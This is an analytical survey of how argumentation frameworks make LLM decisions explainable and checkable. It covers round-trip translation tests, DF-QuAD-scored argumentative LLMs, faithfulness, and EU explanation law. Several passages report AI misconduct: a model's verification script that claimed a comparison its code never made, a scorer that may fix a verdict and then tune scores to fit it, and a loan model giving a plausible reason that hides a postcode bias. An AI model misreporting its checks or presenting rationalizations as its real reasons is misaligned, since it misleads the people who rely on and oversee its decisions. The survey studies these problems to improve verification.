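The identifier `wt1` names another rule, by which Popov's testimony that he had full control of the ball supports the conclusion that he did. The conclusion `-wt1` is an exception to that rule. It does not mean that Popov lacked control, and the wording "doesn't stand on its own" keeps this distinction.

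The rule's first premise is an assumption, so a user who doubts that inconsistent testimony is unreliable can suspend that premise. The program shows which conclusions the change would affect before applying it. It also labels each attack in an explanation by what the attack contradicts, and prints identifiers beside their descriptions so users can compare the two. All the panels draw on the same set of arguments and attacks, which keeps them consistent with each other.

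A correct label can still mislead. Suppose Popov's testimony were the only evidence that he had full control, and the exception above defeated it. ABDA-NL would mark "Popov had full control" as rejected, even though there would be no argument that he *lacked* control. Many readers would take "rejected" to mean "false". The wording "No accepted argument supports this" would be longer but harder to misread.

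### The checks on its language model

When a user asks a question, the server selects passages from the case documents, which include the court's ruling and a law review article, and gives them to the language model with a description of the current arguments and verdicts. The prompt requires the model to treat the engine's verdicts as authoritative and to quote the documents word for word. Before showing the answer, the server checks every citation against the documents and every quotation against the passages it supplied. If an answer fails, the model gets one more attempt. If that also fails, the user sees a short notice instead.

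Bowers and colleagues test verdicts when they decide which models to offer, but do not describe a similar check on the verdicts in each answer. A candidate model has to answer questions and propose rules for all the built-in cases several times, and every status it reports must agree with the engine. This test is strict, but a model that passes it could still misreport a verdict in a case a user has created.

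Each proposed rule goes through three checks. First, the model must return the proposal in a fixed structure that gives the premises and conclusion as identifiers, the rule's type and strength, and a glossary entry for anything new. The program validates this structure and rejects proposals that have missing identifiers or refer to rules that don't exist. The model has three attempts to produce a valid one. A second model call then looks for problems such as a mismatch between the request and the rule, but its notes are only advice. Finally, the program shows the user the proposal as a sentence and in formal notation, and adds it only if the user confirms.

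### What these checks miss

A wrong glossary entry would pass all of these checks. Suppose someone had entered "Popov did not have full control" as the wording for `-wt1`. The engine works only with identifiers, so its verdicts would stay the same. But every sentence about the exception would deny the conclusion instead of questioning the inference, and the wording would look consistent because every panel uses the same glossary.

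The quotation check can also pass when an answer gives the wrong reason. The case documents are only background for the language model, not part of the formal reasoning. The model could therefore explain a verdict with an accurate quotation from the law review article even if none of the 77 arguments contained that point, and the citation would make the added reason more convincing.

A rule can also be well formed without meaning what the user intended. Suppose a user writes "If Hayashi got the ball by luck, he normally has to give it back," and the model creates a new conclusion, `hayashi_gives_back`, when it should use the existing `-hayashi_no_return`. The sentence on the screen matches the request, but the engine treats the two identifiers as unrelated, so the new rule doesn't conflict with any argument that Hayashi can keep the ball. The prompt includes an instruction to reuse existing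 identifiers, and the second model might detect the duplicate, but Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that two runs can differ on this point.

A sample rule in Galitsky's *Discourse Based Argumentation Analysis for LLM Verification* has a similar fault. It infers that a patient has asymmetric joint inflammation if they don't have symmetric joint inflammation. The notation is valid, but the rule also applies to people with healthy joints. If such a person has high uric acid, another rule in the example diagnoses gout.

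*ForEx* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to test models' explanations of logical fallacies, but Lean can accept a proof whose formal premises don't capture what the explanation meant. Proof checkers share this limitation with the solver in GAAR, the program that reconstructs arguments.

In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher describe a larger example, in which a language model read four briefs from a US Supreme Court case about disability access and extracted 40 arguments, 52 attack links and 40 support links. The model also wrote a script to check its work, which confirmed that all 92 links connected existing arguments. The script also reported that the arguments were consistent with the order in which the parties filed their briefs, but the code for that test doesn't compare anything. Bowers and Ludäscher invite readers to inspect the code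 and decide whether to trust it.

A better check came earlier in the same dialogue, when the user asked for evidence that one of the attacks was real. The model quoted a passage from each side, and the two passages differed on what a precedent required. Anyone can look up such quotations in the briefs, though it takes a lawyer to judge whether the legal points conflict.

### Translating the text back

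A more direct test is to translate the text back into formal notation and see whether the same argument comes out. This is called a round-trip test. In the umbrella example, with ⇒ for a defeasible rule and → for a strict one, it goes like this:

1. The program starts with the rule *r ⇒ u*: if the report predicts rain, normally take an umbrella.
2. One translator writes "If the report predicts rain, always take an umbrella."
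3. Another translator, who sees only that sentence, writes *r → u*.
4. The program compares the two rules, finds that one is defeasible and the other strict, and flags the sentence.

The test can miss a mistranslation if the second translator makes a matching error. Suppose the first translator writes the defeasible rule *r ⇒ u* as "always take an umbrella". If the second treats all everyday rules as defeasible, it will translate the sentence back into *r ⇒ u*. The sentence passes because the formal versions agree, but a reader may take "always" to mean that the rule has no exceptions.

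Omissions can go undetected in the same way. The template for Mary's argument leaves out the premise that her claim falls within her subject. A translator familiar with the scheme might restore that premise without being asked. Trajano, Engelmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Translating Natural Language Arguments to Computational Arguments Using LLMs* that a language model did this with a similar argument, adding the premise that medicine covers the causes of cancer. They rightly counted this as a success, because they wanted to understand incomplete arguments. In a round-trip test, however, the added premise would prevent the program from detecting the omission.

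The second translator should therefore translate only what the text contains. Ryu and colleagues give similar instructions to a language model that turns reconstructed arguments into logic. The model must match each premise with exactly one formal premise and leave an invalid argument invalid.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested round-trip translation on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A language model translated each rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again, and a solver compared the two logical versions. The versions agreed for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When they disagreed, the program tried to identify the faulty step and repair it. With the best combination of models, these repairs raised agreement to 90.7% for traffic law and 94.7%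 for wildlife law.

Matching errors can also arise when the process starts from text. If the first translation drops one of a rule's conditions, the English version will lack it too, and so will the second translation. The two logical versions then agree because both omit the same condition.

A separate model compared the original rules with their English back-translations. Across all the repair methods, it judged the two unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the rules that passed the test and 29% of those that failed. The researchers consider this model's judgments noisy, so one of them also examined 25 formal rules without knowing the results. The researcher found 13 of the 14 passing rules faithful to the law and only a minor error in the other, but also found 8 of the 11 failing rules faithful. A faithful rule can fail because the error can occur in a later translation. A failed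 test is therefore a good reason to reread a text, but it doesn't prove the text wrong.

Exceptions were one recurring problem in the rules that no method could repair. When a law suspended a duty under some condition, the English version restated the exception as a positive rule, and the second translation then reversed its meaning. This is a concern for defeasible arguments, which depend heavily on exceptions.

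Defeasible arguments also need a different method of comparison. In classical logic, "if *r* then *u*" is equivalent to "if not *u* then not *r*", but this often fails for rules with exceptions, such as "if the report predicts rain, you should take an umbrella". If you shouldn't take one because you will be indoors, the report may still predict rain. It is safer to compare the premises, the type of rule and the conclusion separately. Comparing only the verdicts would be too weak, because different arguments can have the same verdict. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, describe a similar problem in mathematics, where some checks catch false statements but miss true ones that differ from what the author meant.

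Other round-trip tests check even less. *ITPEval* (2026) verified formal mathematical statements before and after translating them into English and back, but this only shows that each version is well formed. About a third passed both times in the formal languages Rocq and HOL Light, compared with about 11% in Lean. In Isabelle, only 4.3% passed the final check. A pass rate may therefore depend as much on the formal language as on whether the meaning survived.

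### Comparing two texts in English

A program can avoid the second formal translation by comparing English with English. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) does this for specifications, which are formal statements of what software must do. One language model describes the specification in English without access to the original request. Another compares that description with the request, without access to the specification. In one example, the request was to remove the first item in a list, but the specification required removing the last. The first model described the specification correctly, and the second detected the mismatch.

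The researchers tested this on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements in four languages. Their measure, macro recall, averages the share of faithful statements that the method accepts and the share of faulty ones that it catches:

| Method | Macro recall in the four languages |
|---|---|
| One model sees the request and the formal statement | 79.6–84.0% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewordings and common errors | 83.0–88.9% |
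| Two models, as described above | 87.9–93.1% |

When the first model could see the request, the method caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faulty statements, probably because the descriptions began to repeat what the user had asked for. Using two steps helped less with better models, though. The strongest judge Amster and colleagues tested did about as well in a single step when it had the list. They also cite an earlier comparison in which a round trip did clearly worse than a model that saw both sides.

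This helps explain the weakness in ABDA-NL's confirmation step. The templates write each sentence from the formal rule, much as the first model does here. But when a rule contains a new identifier, the model that read the user's request also writes the identifier's glossary entry. The sentence about `hayashi_gives_back` therefore repeats the user's words and doesn't show that the identifier is unconnected to the rest of the case. Listing the existing arguments that the new rule would attack would expose the problem, because the list would be empty.

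An overall judgment that two texts match can miss a small difference. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, compare the texts clause by clause in both directions. This would suit arguments well, because checking that each formal premise appears in the text would reveal omissions, and checking that each statement in the text appears in the formal argument would reveal added reasons, such as Mary's years of treating lung cancer.

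### How accurately language models translate arguments

Trajano and colleagues provided an early measurement in 2024. They gave the model Mixtral 8x7B 100 arguments based on ten argument schemes, with one worked example for each scheme. Three experts then judged the formal versions:

| Question | Experts who agreed, all schemes | Simple schemes only |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model follow the scheme? | 79.3% | 79% |
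| Did it fill the slots correctly? | 91% | 97% |
| Did the contents of the slots make good sense? | 83% | 100% |

Half of the schemes were simple, with slots that each took a single term such as "doctor". The others were complex, with slots that needed a whole statement such as "smoking causes cancer". The averages imply that experts approved the slot contents only about 66% of the time for these complex schemes. In preliminary tests, two or three worked examples fixed 38% to 46% of the problems the experts had identified.

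People make such mistakes too. In the paper's example of the scheme, Peter is the doctor, but John asserts that smoking causes cancer. The sentence reads naturally, so readers can easily overlook that the argument gives no reason to believe John.

Mixtral is now far behind current models, and newer systems also let a program review the translation and send it back for correction. *CAF-Gen* (2026) uses one language model to build arguments in the Carneades format and another to review them. Repeated revision raised the share of acceptable results from 34.6% to 91.3%. These percentages measure whether the structures met the system's standards, which is not quite the same as whether they matched what a speaker meant.

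Ishay (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, had language models translate problems into answer set programming, a notation that can express default rules and their exceptions. On problems that required such rules, this worked much better than translation into a notation that can't express them. Most of the improvement across the six sets of problems came from letting the model correct its program using feedback from the solver. The notation matters as well as the model, since a translator can't preserve "normally" if the notation can't express it.

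The design of the translation method can also introduce the error. Galitsky converts a model's medical advice into rules, treating the main point of a passage as strict and its supporting details as defeasible, but a main point can also have exceptions. For example, "The patient must immediately start a course of antibiotics" becomes a strict rule for anyone with bacterial pneumonia, with no exception for allergies.

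Galitsky's program then compares the conclusion that follows from the rules with the model's own answer, and treats the answer as wrong if they differ. On three sets of 1,000 questions and answers, half of which contained deliberately inserted contradictions, the program raised the F1 score for detecting them from 0.49–0.61 with GPT-5 alone to 0.68–0.77. But if the translation had turned "normally" into "always", the program could reject a correct answer because of an error in the formal version.

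## Whether the displayed argument produced the answer

Galitsky's program turns a language model's medical advice into rules after the model has given the advice. Those rules and an English version of them may be accurate, but they did not produce the advice. If a doctor corrected a faulty rule, the model would still give the next patient the same advice. A text can therefore match a formal argument exactly without showing how the system reached its answer.

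### Three ways to connect an argument to an answer

Designers connect arguments to answers in three main ways, and each lets a reader verify something different.

| Design | Where the answer comes from | What a reader can verify | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based engine | A program computes the answer from the displayed arguments. | That the answer follows, and which premises it depends on | Why people chose those premises and rules |
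| Model-scored arguments | A language model writes arguments and scores them, and a fixed formula turns the scores into an answer. | The calculation, and the effect of changing a score | Why the model wrote those arguments and gave them those scores |
| Argument written afterwards | A language model answers first, and a model or program then supplies an argument. | Whether the argument is a good one | Whether the argument had any influence on the answer |

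ABDA-NL, a rule-based engine, derives its verdicts only from its arguments, so a user who suspends a premise can see exactly what depended on it.

A reader can't tell from an argument written after the answer whether it produced that answer. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and, when the applicant asks why, writes that the repayments would be too high for her income. She can check both figures and may find that the argument is good. But the model may have refused because of her postcode, in which case a pay rise won't help when she applies again.

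A model's own account of its reasoning doesn't establish whether the displayed argument produced the answer. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a model generates such accounts in the same way as its answers, without access to information about how it reached those answers. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that these accounts help predict the model's behaviour.

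Model-scored arguments fall between these two designs, and it is harder to say how much they explain.

### How an argumentative language model reaches a verdict

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, designed a system that decides whether a claim is true or false. It works in three steps:

1. *Writing arguments.* A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a larger version, it also writes one argument for and one against each of those, which makes six arguments in all.
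2. *Scoring them.* The model gives each argument a **base score** between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is before anyone considers the other arguments.
3. *Combining the scores.* A fixed formula called DF-QuAD works out a final score for the claim. If that score is above 0.5, the system's verdict is "true". Otherwise it is "false".

The claim needs its own base score, which designers can set to a neutral 0.5 or have the model supply.

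The formula first combines all the arguments on the same side. If their strengths are *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, then:

> combined strength = 1 − (1 − *v*₁) × (1 − *v*₂) × … × (1 − *v*ₙ)

A single argument keeps its own strength, and two arguments of strength 0.5 combine to 0.75. A side with no arguments has a strength of 0. Write *for* and *against* for the combined strengths of the two sides, and *base* for the claim's base score. The final score is then:

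> if *for* is greater than *against*: *base* + (1 − *base*) × (*for* − *against*)
>
> otherwise: *base* − *base* × (*against* − *for*)

One of the paper's examples is the claim that it is a good idea to drink milk when you have a cough. The argument for it is that milk is a traditional remedy, and the argument against it is that no scientific studies have confirmed that it works. Suppose the model gives these arguments scores of 0.4 and 0.7 (invented here for illustration) and the claim starts at 0.5. The final score is:

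> 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.35

The verdict is "false".

### Contesting the verdict

A user may think that 0.7 is too high, because a lack of studies doesn't show that a remedy fails. If the user lowers that score to 0.3, the argument for the claim becomes the stronger one:

> 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.55

The verdict changes to "true". The user could instead leave the score alone and add the objection as a new argument that attacks the one about studies. If the new argument had a score of 0.6, it would reduce the strength of the argument about studies to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.28. The claim's final strength would then be 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.28) = 0.56, which also gives "true". Adding an argument takes more effort than changing a score, but it lets the next reader see why the verdict changed, which a changed score does not.

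In a published example, the model Mixtral classified a true claim as false. The argument against the claim contained a fallacy, and lowering its score from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected the verdict.

Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument for the claim never lowers the final score, and raising the score of an argument against it never raises the final score. The final score may stay the same, for instance when it is already 0. An ordinary chatbot offers no such guarantee, since it may ignore an objection or accept a bad one. But the proof covers only the direction in which the final score moves. A believer in milk who raises the traditional-remedy score to 0.9 will also get the verdict "true".

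*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a web application. Users can move a slider to change a score, add arguments to a diagram, or type information into a chat window for the system to turn into arguments. They can also upload documents they trust for the model to draw on when it writes its arguments. The paper reports no accuracy figures or tests with users.

The application allows up to four arguments for the claim and four against it, and as many for and against each of those, so a user could face 72 arguments. Few people would check them all. Freedman and colleagues suggest using existing methods to find the arguments that affect the result most, so that people can check those first.

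With larger sets of arguments, the same point may also be counted twice. The formula treats every argument as separate, so if the model words one objection in two ways and gives each version 0.5, the objection counts as 0.75. A program that writes the text could warn the reader about arguments that look alike. It should also name the formula, because the application offers three, which may give different verdicts.

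In both of these systems, a correction affects only the case in front of the user. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes *ArgEval*, a system in which corrections carry over to later cases. The paper tests it on treatment for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads the clinical guidelines once and writes general arguments for and against each treatment, with the conditions under which each argument applies. For example, one argument against a treatment applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning. For each new patient, the program keeps the arguments whose conditions hold and calculates the result from them.

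If a doctor corrects the score of a general argument, the correction also applies to every later patient who meets the argument's conditions. In a case study, a correction prompted by a single case substantially improved the system's performance. But a mistaken correction would also affect every such patient, so a hospital would need to decide who may make corrections and who reviews them.

### How accurate the verdicts are

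Freedman and colleagues tested seven language models on 500 claims from each of three collections. One collection covers common misconceptions, one requires several steps of reasoning, and one comes from medical exam questions. Half of the claims were true, so guessing would score about 50%. They also tested a larger model, GPT-4o, on the medical claims. The averages here are simple means of the published results:

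| Method | Average of seven models on three collections | GPT-4o on medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true | 66.4% | 85% |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning first | 68.1% | 85% |
| Ask only for a confidence score for the claim | 65.7% | 82% |
| Two arguments, claim starts at the model's own score | 66.0% | 83% |
| Six arguments, claim starts at the model's own score | 65.4% | 80% |
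| Two arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 60.4% | 74% |
| Six arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 61.6% | 76% |

Argumentative models provide arguments to inspect and are about as accurate as direct questioning when the model supplies the claim's starting score. But the arguments add little to that accuracy, since a confidence score for the claim is almost as accurate without them. When the claim starts at 0.5, so that only the arguments can change its score, average accuracy falls by four to six percentage points. Much of the accuracy seems to come from the model's starting score, for which the system displays no reasons.

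That opinion can also outweigh the arguments. Suppose the model gives the claim about milk a starting score of 0.9 and, as before, scores the argument against it 0.7 and the argument for it 0.4. The final score is then 0.9 − 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.63, and the verdict is "true" even though the displayed argument against the claim is much stronger. At that starting score, the argument against has to score more than 0.44 higher than the argument for to make the verdict "false".

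The paper's main illustration shows a milder version of this. The argument for the claim scores 0.85, the argument against it scores 0.70, and the final score is 0.75. A neutral starting score of 0.5 would have given only 0.575, so the claim must have started at about 0.7. Explaining this verdict by the two arguments alone would leave out most of what put the claim above 0.5. The program should print the starting score and label it as coming from the model.

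The arguments' scores matter just as much. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of obtaining them. The simplest is to ask the model for a score. The other three take ten samples from the model and measure how much they agree in meaning, on the theory that samples vary more when the model is uncertain.

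Asking GPT-4o mini for a score gave 74.8% accuracy on the claims about misconceptions, with one argument on each side and a neutral start. In the same setup, one of the sampling methods gave 61.0% and another 51.2%, which is barely better than guessing. Asking for a score did best in 25 of the 36 combinations of model, collection and settings. The researchers ran each experiment once and used fairly small models, so the exact ranking may not hold for current ones. But the same formula could give good verdicts or nearly random ones, depending on where its numbers came from.

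### Training a model to score arguments

In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (May 2026), Freedman, Dejl and colleagues addressed the problem of the starting score by fixing it at 0.5 for every claim and training a separate model to score the arguments. They also allowed any number of arguments on each side and added a third verdict, "uncertain", for final scores between one third and two thirds.

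Training requires claims with known verdicts, but nobody has to grade the individual arguments. If a true claim receives a final score of 0.4, the error passes back through the formula, and training adjusts the scoring model to score the supporting arguments higher and the attacking ones lower. The researchers also trained the model that writes the arguments by rewarding it when its arguments led to the right verdict, but this helped less.

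The researchers tested the model Qwen3-8B on two sets of claims. The first had 750 claims, divided equally among the three verdicts. The second, AVeriTeC, had 1,746 real-world claims, most of them false, so the researchers averaged the accuracy for the three verdicts.

| Method | Balanced set | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no extra training | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct answer, best training method for each set | 65.9% | 48.5% |
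| Arguments with untrained scores | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Arguments with trained scores | 67.7% | 46.0% |

With trained scores, the arguments performed as well as direct answers, without a hidden judgement of the claim built into the starting score. This improves on the 2025 method, where a neutral starting score lowered performance by several points.

Another of their tests raises a doubt about what the trained scores mean. GPT-5 wrote sets of four arguments in descending order of quality, and the researchers measured how well each scoring method reproduced that order, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The untrained scores reached 0.88. The trained scores in the table reached only 0.71, so training that improved the verdicts made the scores a worse guide to the quality of the arguments, at least as GPT-5 judged it. Further training on ranked arguments and paraphrases raised the agreement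 to 0.92, but accuracy on the balanced set dropped to 58.4%, about where it had been with untrained scores. (On AVeriTeC it stayed about the same, at 46.6%.)

After this training, a score of 0.8 may mean only that scoring such arguments at 0.8 tends to produce the right verdict, though readers will naturally take it to mean that the argument is strong.

### What "faithful" covers

Freedman and colleagues call their explanations faithful because the verdict follows from the displayed arguments and scores by a fixed calculation, much as a decision tree's output follows from its rules. In the 2026 paper, they use the more precise term "procedural faithfulness". The claim is correct, and this kind of faithfulness has some value because anyone can repeat the calculation, and the system can't display one set of arguments while computing the verdict from another.

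But the calculation begins with the scores, and the screen shows no explanation of them. An extended version of the 2025 paper (2024) includes the researchers' instructions, which told the model to give a single percentage based on both how well an argument supports or refutes the statement and how accurate the argument is. A score of 0.3 could therefore mean that an argument is true but barely relevant, or relevant but probably false. Someone who wants to dispute the score needs to know which, so that they can address the inference in the first case or a premise in the second.

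*MARS* (2026) describes a similar design for analysing malicious software, in which a language model assigns a category and a severity to each finding and a fixed policy calculates a risk score. According to the paper, people can inspect and replay the calculation, but this does not show that the findings are correct or reveal the model's internal reasoning. The score is repeatable only for the same findings, and the model may produce different ones on the next run.

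A more serious possibility is that the scoring model reaches a verdict on the claim first and scores the arguments to match. The model receives the claim as well as the argument. If its training data has already led it to treat the claim about milk as false, it could give low scores to every argument for the claim and high scores to every argument against it. Every step of the arithmetic would still be correct, but the display would wrongly suggest that the scores produced the verdict. Training on verdicts could make this worse, because it rewards the right verdict however the model arrives at it.

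The ranking test gives some reassurance, because a scoring model that used only the claim would give all four of GPT-5's arguments about the same score. Even the agreement of 0.71 shows that the content of the arguments made a difference. A more direct test would replace an argument with an irrelevant sentence and measure how far the score falls. If the score hardly changes, the argument contributed less to it than the display suggests.

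Readers can also check an argument without knowing why the model gave it a particular score. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) propose linking each argument to the passage it came from, so people can find unsupported claims. For the argument about milk, a link to a review of cough remedies would be more useful than the number 0.7.

### Whether a good argument is enough

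In *The Argument is the Explanation*, Cakar and Kristensson (2026) argue that people worry too much about what happens inside a model. We can't observe the neural processes behind a colleague's advice either, and society manages by judging the arguments and evidence people give. They want to treat AI systems the same way. Methods that explain a model's behaviour after the fact usually cover one output at a time and don't show that the output is correct, whereas a verified argument gives a reason to accept the output.

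Their own system applies this to risk assessment. Language-model agents write a report, and other models pick out its statements and label which ones support or attack each other. The user supplies a list of facts, and the program flags any statement that a fact contradicts. The argument graph is therefore built after the report is finished. That suits their purpose, because they want to know whether the report is right, not why the agents wrote it.

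The evidence for the system is limited. The system's classifier labelled about four in five pairs of statements correctly on test texts, so a large graph will contain many wrong links. In the fact-checking demonstration, Cakar and Kristensson planted facts that contradicted statements they had chosen by hand, and the program found the contradictions. This shows that such checking is possible, but it does not measure how many errors the program would miss in ordinary use.

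Bowers and Ludäscher take a similar position and give the example of a language model that stated that 474,397,531 is prime. The model then produced a certificate, which consists of the prime factors of 474,397,530 (2 × 3 × 5 × 251³) and another number that passes certain arithmetic tests. Anyone can carry out those tests, and if they succeed, 474,397,531 is prime however the model found the certificate, even if it guessed.

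Most arguments in law, medicine and lending are defeasible, meaning that a good argument for a conclusion can exist alongside a better one against it. Whoever selects the arguments can therefore influence the outcome. The applicant who was refused a loan may find the argument about her income convincing even if the model was responding to her postcode. In that case, the model would also refuse richer applicants from the same area, with some other plausible reason displayed to each of them. No single argument would reveal this, so someone would have to compare many decisions, or change the postcode on an application and run it again.

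The comparison with people also has limits, because stated reasons are not always enough for people either. A judge who owns shares in one of the companies in a case has to step aside, however well argued the judgment would be, because readers can't tell from a judgment whether the shares affected it.

A verified argument is often enough for a reader who only wants to know whether to believe a claim, especially when the evidence is conclusive. But to predict what the system will do next, or to stop it from repeating a mistake, the reader needs to know what produced the answer.

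### What European law requires

European law gives some people a right to an explanation, and the courts have begun to define what counts as one. The EU Court of Justice decided one such case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. She asked how the assessment worked under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that significantly affect them.

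The court held that the company responsible must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

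Article 86 of the EU AI Act separately gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, 2026). The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even when a member of staff makes the final decision, but only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it.

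It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, postponed parts of the AI Act. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so on its wording the article already applies. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on that classification, so an organisation could argue that nobody can use the right before then.

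A readable argument could help with several of these duties, to different degrees:

| Duty | What a readable argument could contribute | What else the explanation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the procedure and principles actually applied (GDPR) | The arguments from which the system computed the result, in plain language | The personal data used and, for model-scored arguments, where the scores came from |
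| Show how different data would have changed the result (suggested by the court) | A second calculation with one fact changed | Evidence that the system gives stable results when someone repeats a run |
| Explain the main elements of the decision (Article 86) | The arguments that decided the case, and the main objections with the reasons they failed | Any considerations that staff added |
| Explain the AI system's role (Article 86) | Very little | Who made the final decision, and how far they relied on the system |

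A rule-based engine fits the words "actually applied" best, because its arguments are the procedure. When a model scores the arguments, a company could truthfully describe the arguments and the formula, but a customer who learned that "payment history" had scored 0.7 against her would still not know why it got that score. An argument written after the decision is the riskiest basis for an explanation, because it might be clear, persuasive and correct about her finances without describing what the system did with her data.

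## Whether readers judge better with arguments in words

A customer who receives a clear and accurate account of a bank's decision may still overlook a mistake in the decision. Designers hope that readable arguments will make such mistakes easier to find, but few experiments have tested this directly.

### Understanding, agreement, trust and checking

Suppose a program prints: "Dr Bradshaw, a family physician, is an expert. He says that certain exotic atoms hold the key to nuclear fusion at room temperature. So, presumably, they do." An experiment could measure four things about someone who reads this:

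- *Understanding.* Can the reader state the conclusion and the reasons for it?
- *Agreement.* Does the reader accept the conclusion that the program accepts?
- *Trust.* Does the reader rate the program as reliable, or plan to use it?
- *Checking.* Does the reader notice that a physician is not an expert on fusion?

A reader could restate the argument, accept its conclusion and praise the program without noticing the problem. Accepting the conclusion would be a bad sign, because the program is wrong. Only the last measure, whether the reader notices the problem, directly tests how well the reader checks the argument.

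The usual failure is *overreliance*, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's output when it is incorrect, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. The opposite mistake is to reject correct output. A reader who rejected everything would catch every error, so an experiment has to include sound arguments as well as faulty ones.

Trust ratings are a poor substitute for these measures. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports, from a review of earlier research, that designs that encouraged people to deliberate reduced overreliance even though people rated them less favourably. Choosing the design with the best ratings might therefore lead people to accept more errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) also treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes. A reader can doubt an answer and still follow it because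 checking would take too long.

### Whether readers reach the program's verdict

In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren (2014) built small sets of formal arguments, wrote each set out by hand as a short text, and measured the agreement between readers' conclusions and the formal verdicts.

The texts covered a weather forecast, a political debate, the sale of a used car and a romantic relationship. In the basic version of each, AAA and BBB support opposite conclusions and there is a reason to prefer BBB, so the formal system accepts BBB's argument. The extended version adds an argument that removes this advantage, which leaves the conflict undecided.

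In the political text, for example, a politician argues that the citizens of Region X will be poorer if it becomes independent. A financial expert presents a document showing that they will not. In the extended version, the moderator mentions more recent research in which several economists dispute the document.

The researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Of the 366 who started, 199 failed a short English test and six dropped out. The remaining 161 each read one of the eight texts, which left only 16 to 25 readers per text. They chose between AAA's conclusion, BBB's conclusion and "cannot tell":

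| Subject | Basic: AAA | Basic: BBB | Basic: cannot tell | Extended: AAA | Extended: BBB | Extended: cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 5.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 15.8% | 21.1% | 63.2% |
| Politics | 5.3% | 63.2% | 31.6% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 68.4% |
| Used car | 0.0% | 68.2% | 31.8% | 23.8% | 23.8% | 52.4% |
| Romance | 12.5% | 68.8% | 18.8% | 48.0% | 36.0% | 16.0% |

The formal verdict was the most common answer for seven of the eight texts. Across the basic versions, 62% of readers agreed with BBB. Across the extended versions, 48% said they could not tell. This was the most common answer, but not quite the majority the researchers had predicted.

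The exception was the extended romance text, where nearly half the readers sided with AAA and few were undecided. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren suggest that people may treat such a personal subject differently, or that the difference may come from the text's logical form, since only this text added an argument that directly contradicted the preference for BBB.

Readers also rated the statement "BBB is more trustworthy than AAA", the formal system's reason for preferring BBB, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The median rating was 6.5 for the basic used-car text but only 2 for the basic romance text, yet just under 70% of readers sided with BBB in each case. At least some readers of the romance text must therefore have agreed with the system's verdict but rejected its reason. A count of verdicts alone would treat them as persuaded by the argument.

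### The readers who would not trust a forecast

In the basic weather text, AAA's forecasting service predicts rain tomorrow. BBB's service predicts cloud but no rain, and everyone knows that BBB's forecasts are more accurate. Ten of the 20 readers concluded that it would not rain, one concluded that it would, and nine said they could not conclude anything.

Most of those nine gave reasons related to weather forecasting. One wrote, "All weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate." The used-car text had the same formal structure, but its undecided readers mostly said they lacked information, for example, "I have two conflicting reports."

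The reader who distrusted all forecasts seems to have supplied an unstated premise that even the better forecaster is not accurate enough to settle the question. In the formal system, each forecast supports its conclusion only if no exception applies, and general unreliability could be entered as an exception for both. The program would then accept neither forecast and give the same answer as the nine. Their answer was therefore reasonable, given what they believed. It differed from the program's because the program lacked their premise, not because they had failed to follow the argument.

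The 45% figure is less certain than this explanation. With so few readers per text, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the answers to the four basic texts. The readers' own comments are better evidence that they brought outside knowledge to the task.

Four years later, in *On Scientific Enquiry and Computational Argumentation*, Cerutti (2018) criticised the experiment because other wordings might have served the same purpose and different audiences need different amounts of explanation. He wondered whether the results would change if the text gave BBB's forecast first and then described AAA as "known to be untrustworthy".

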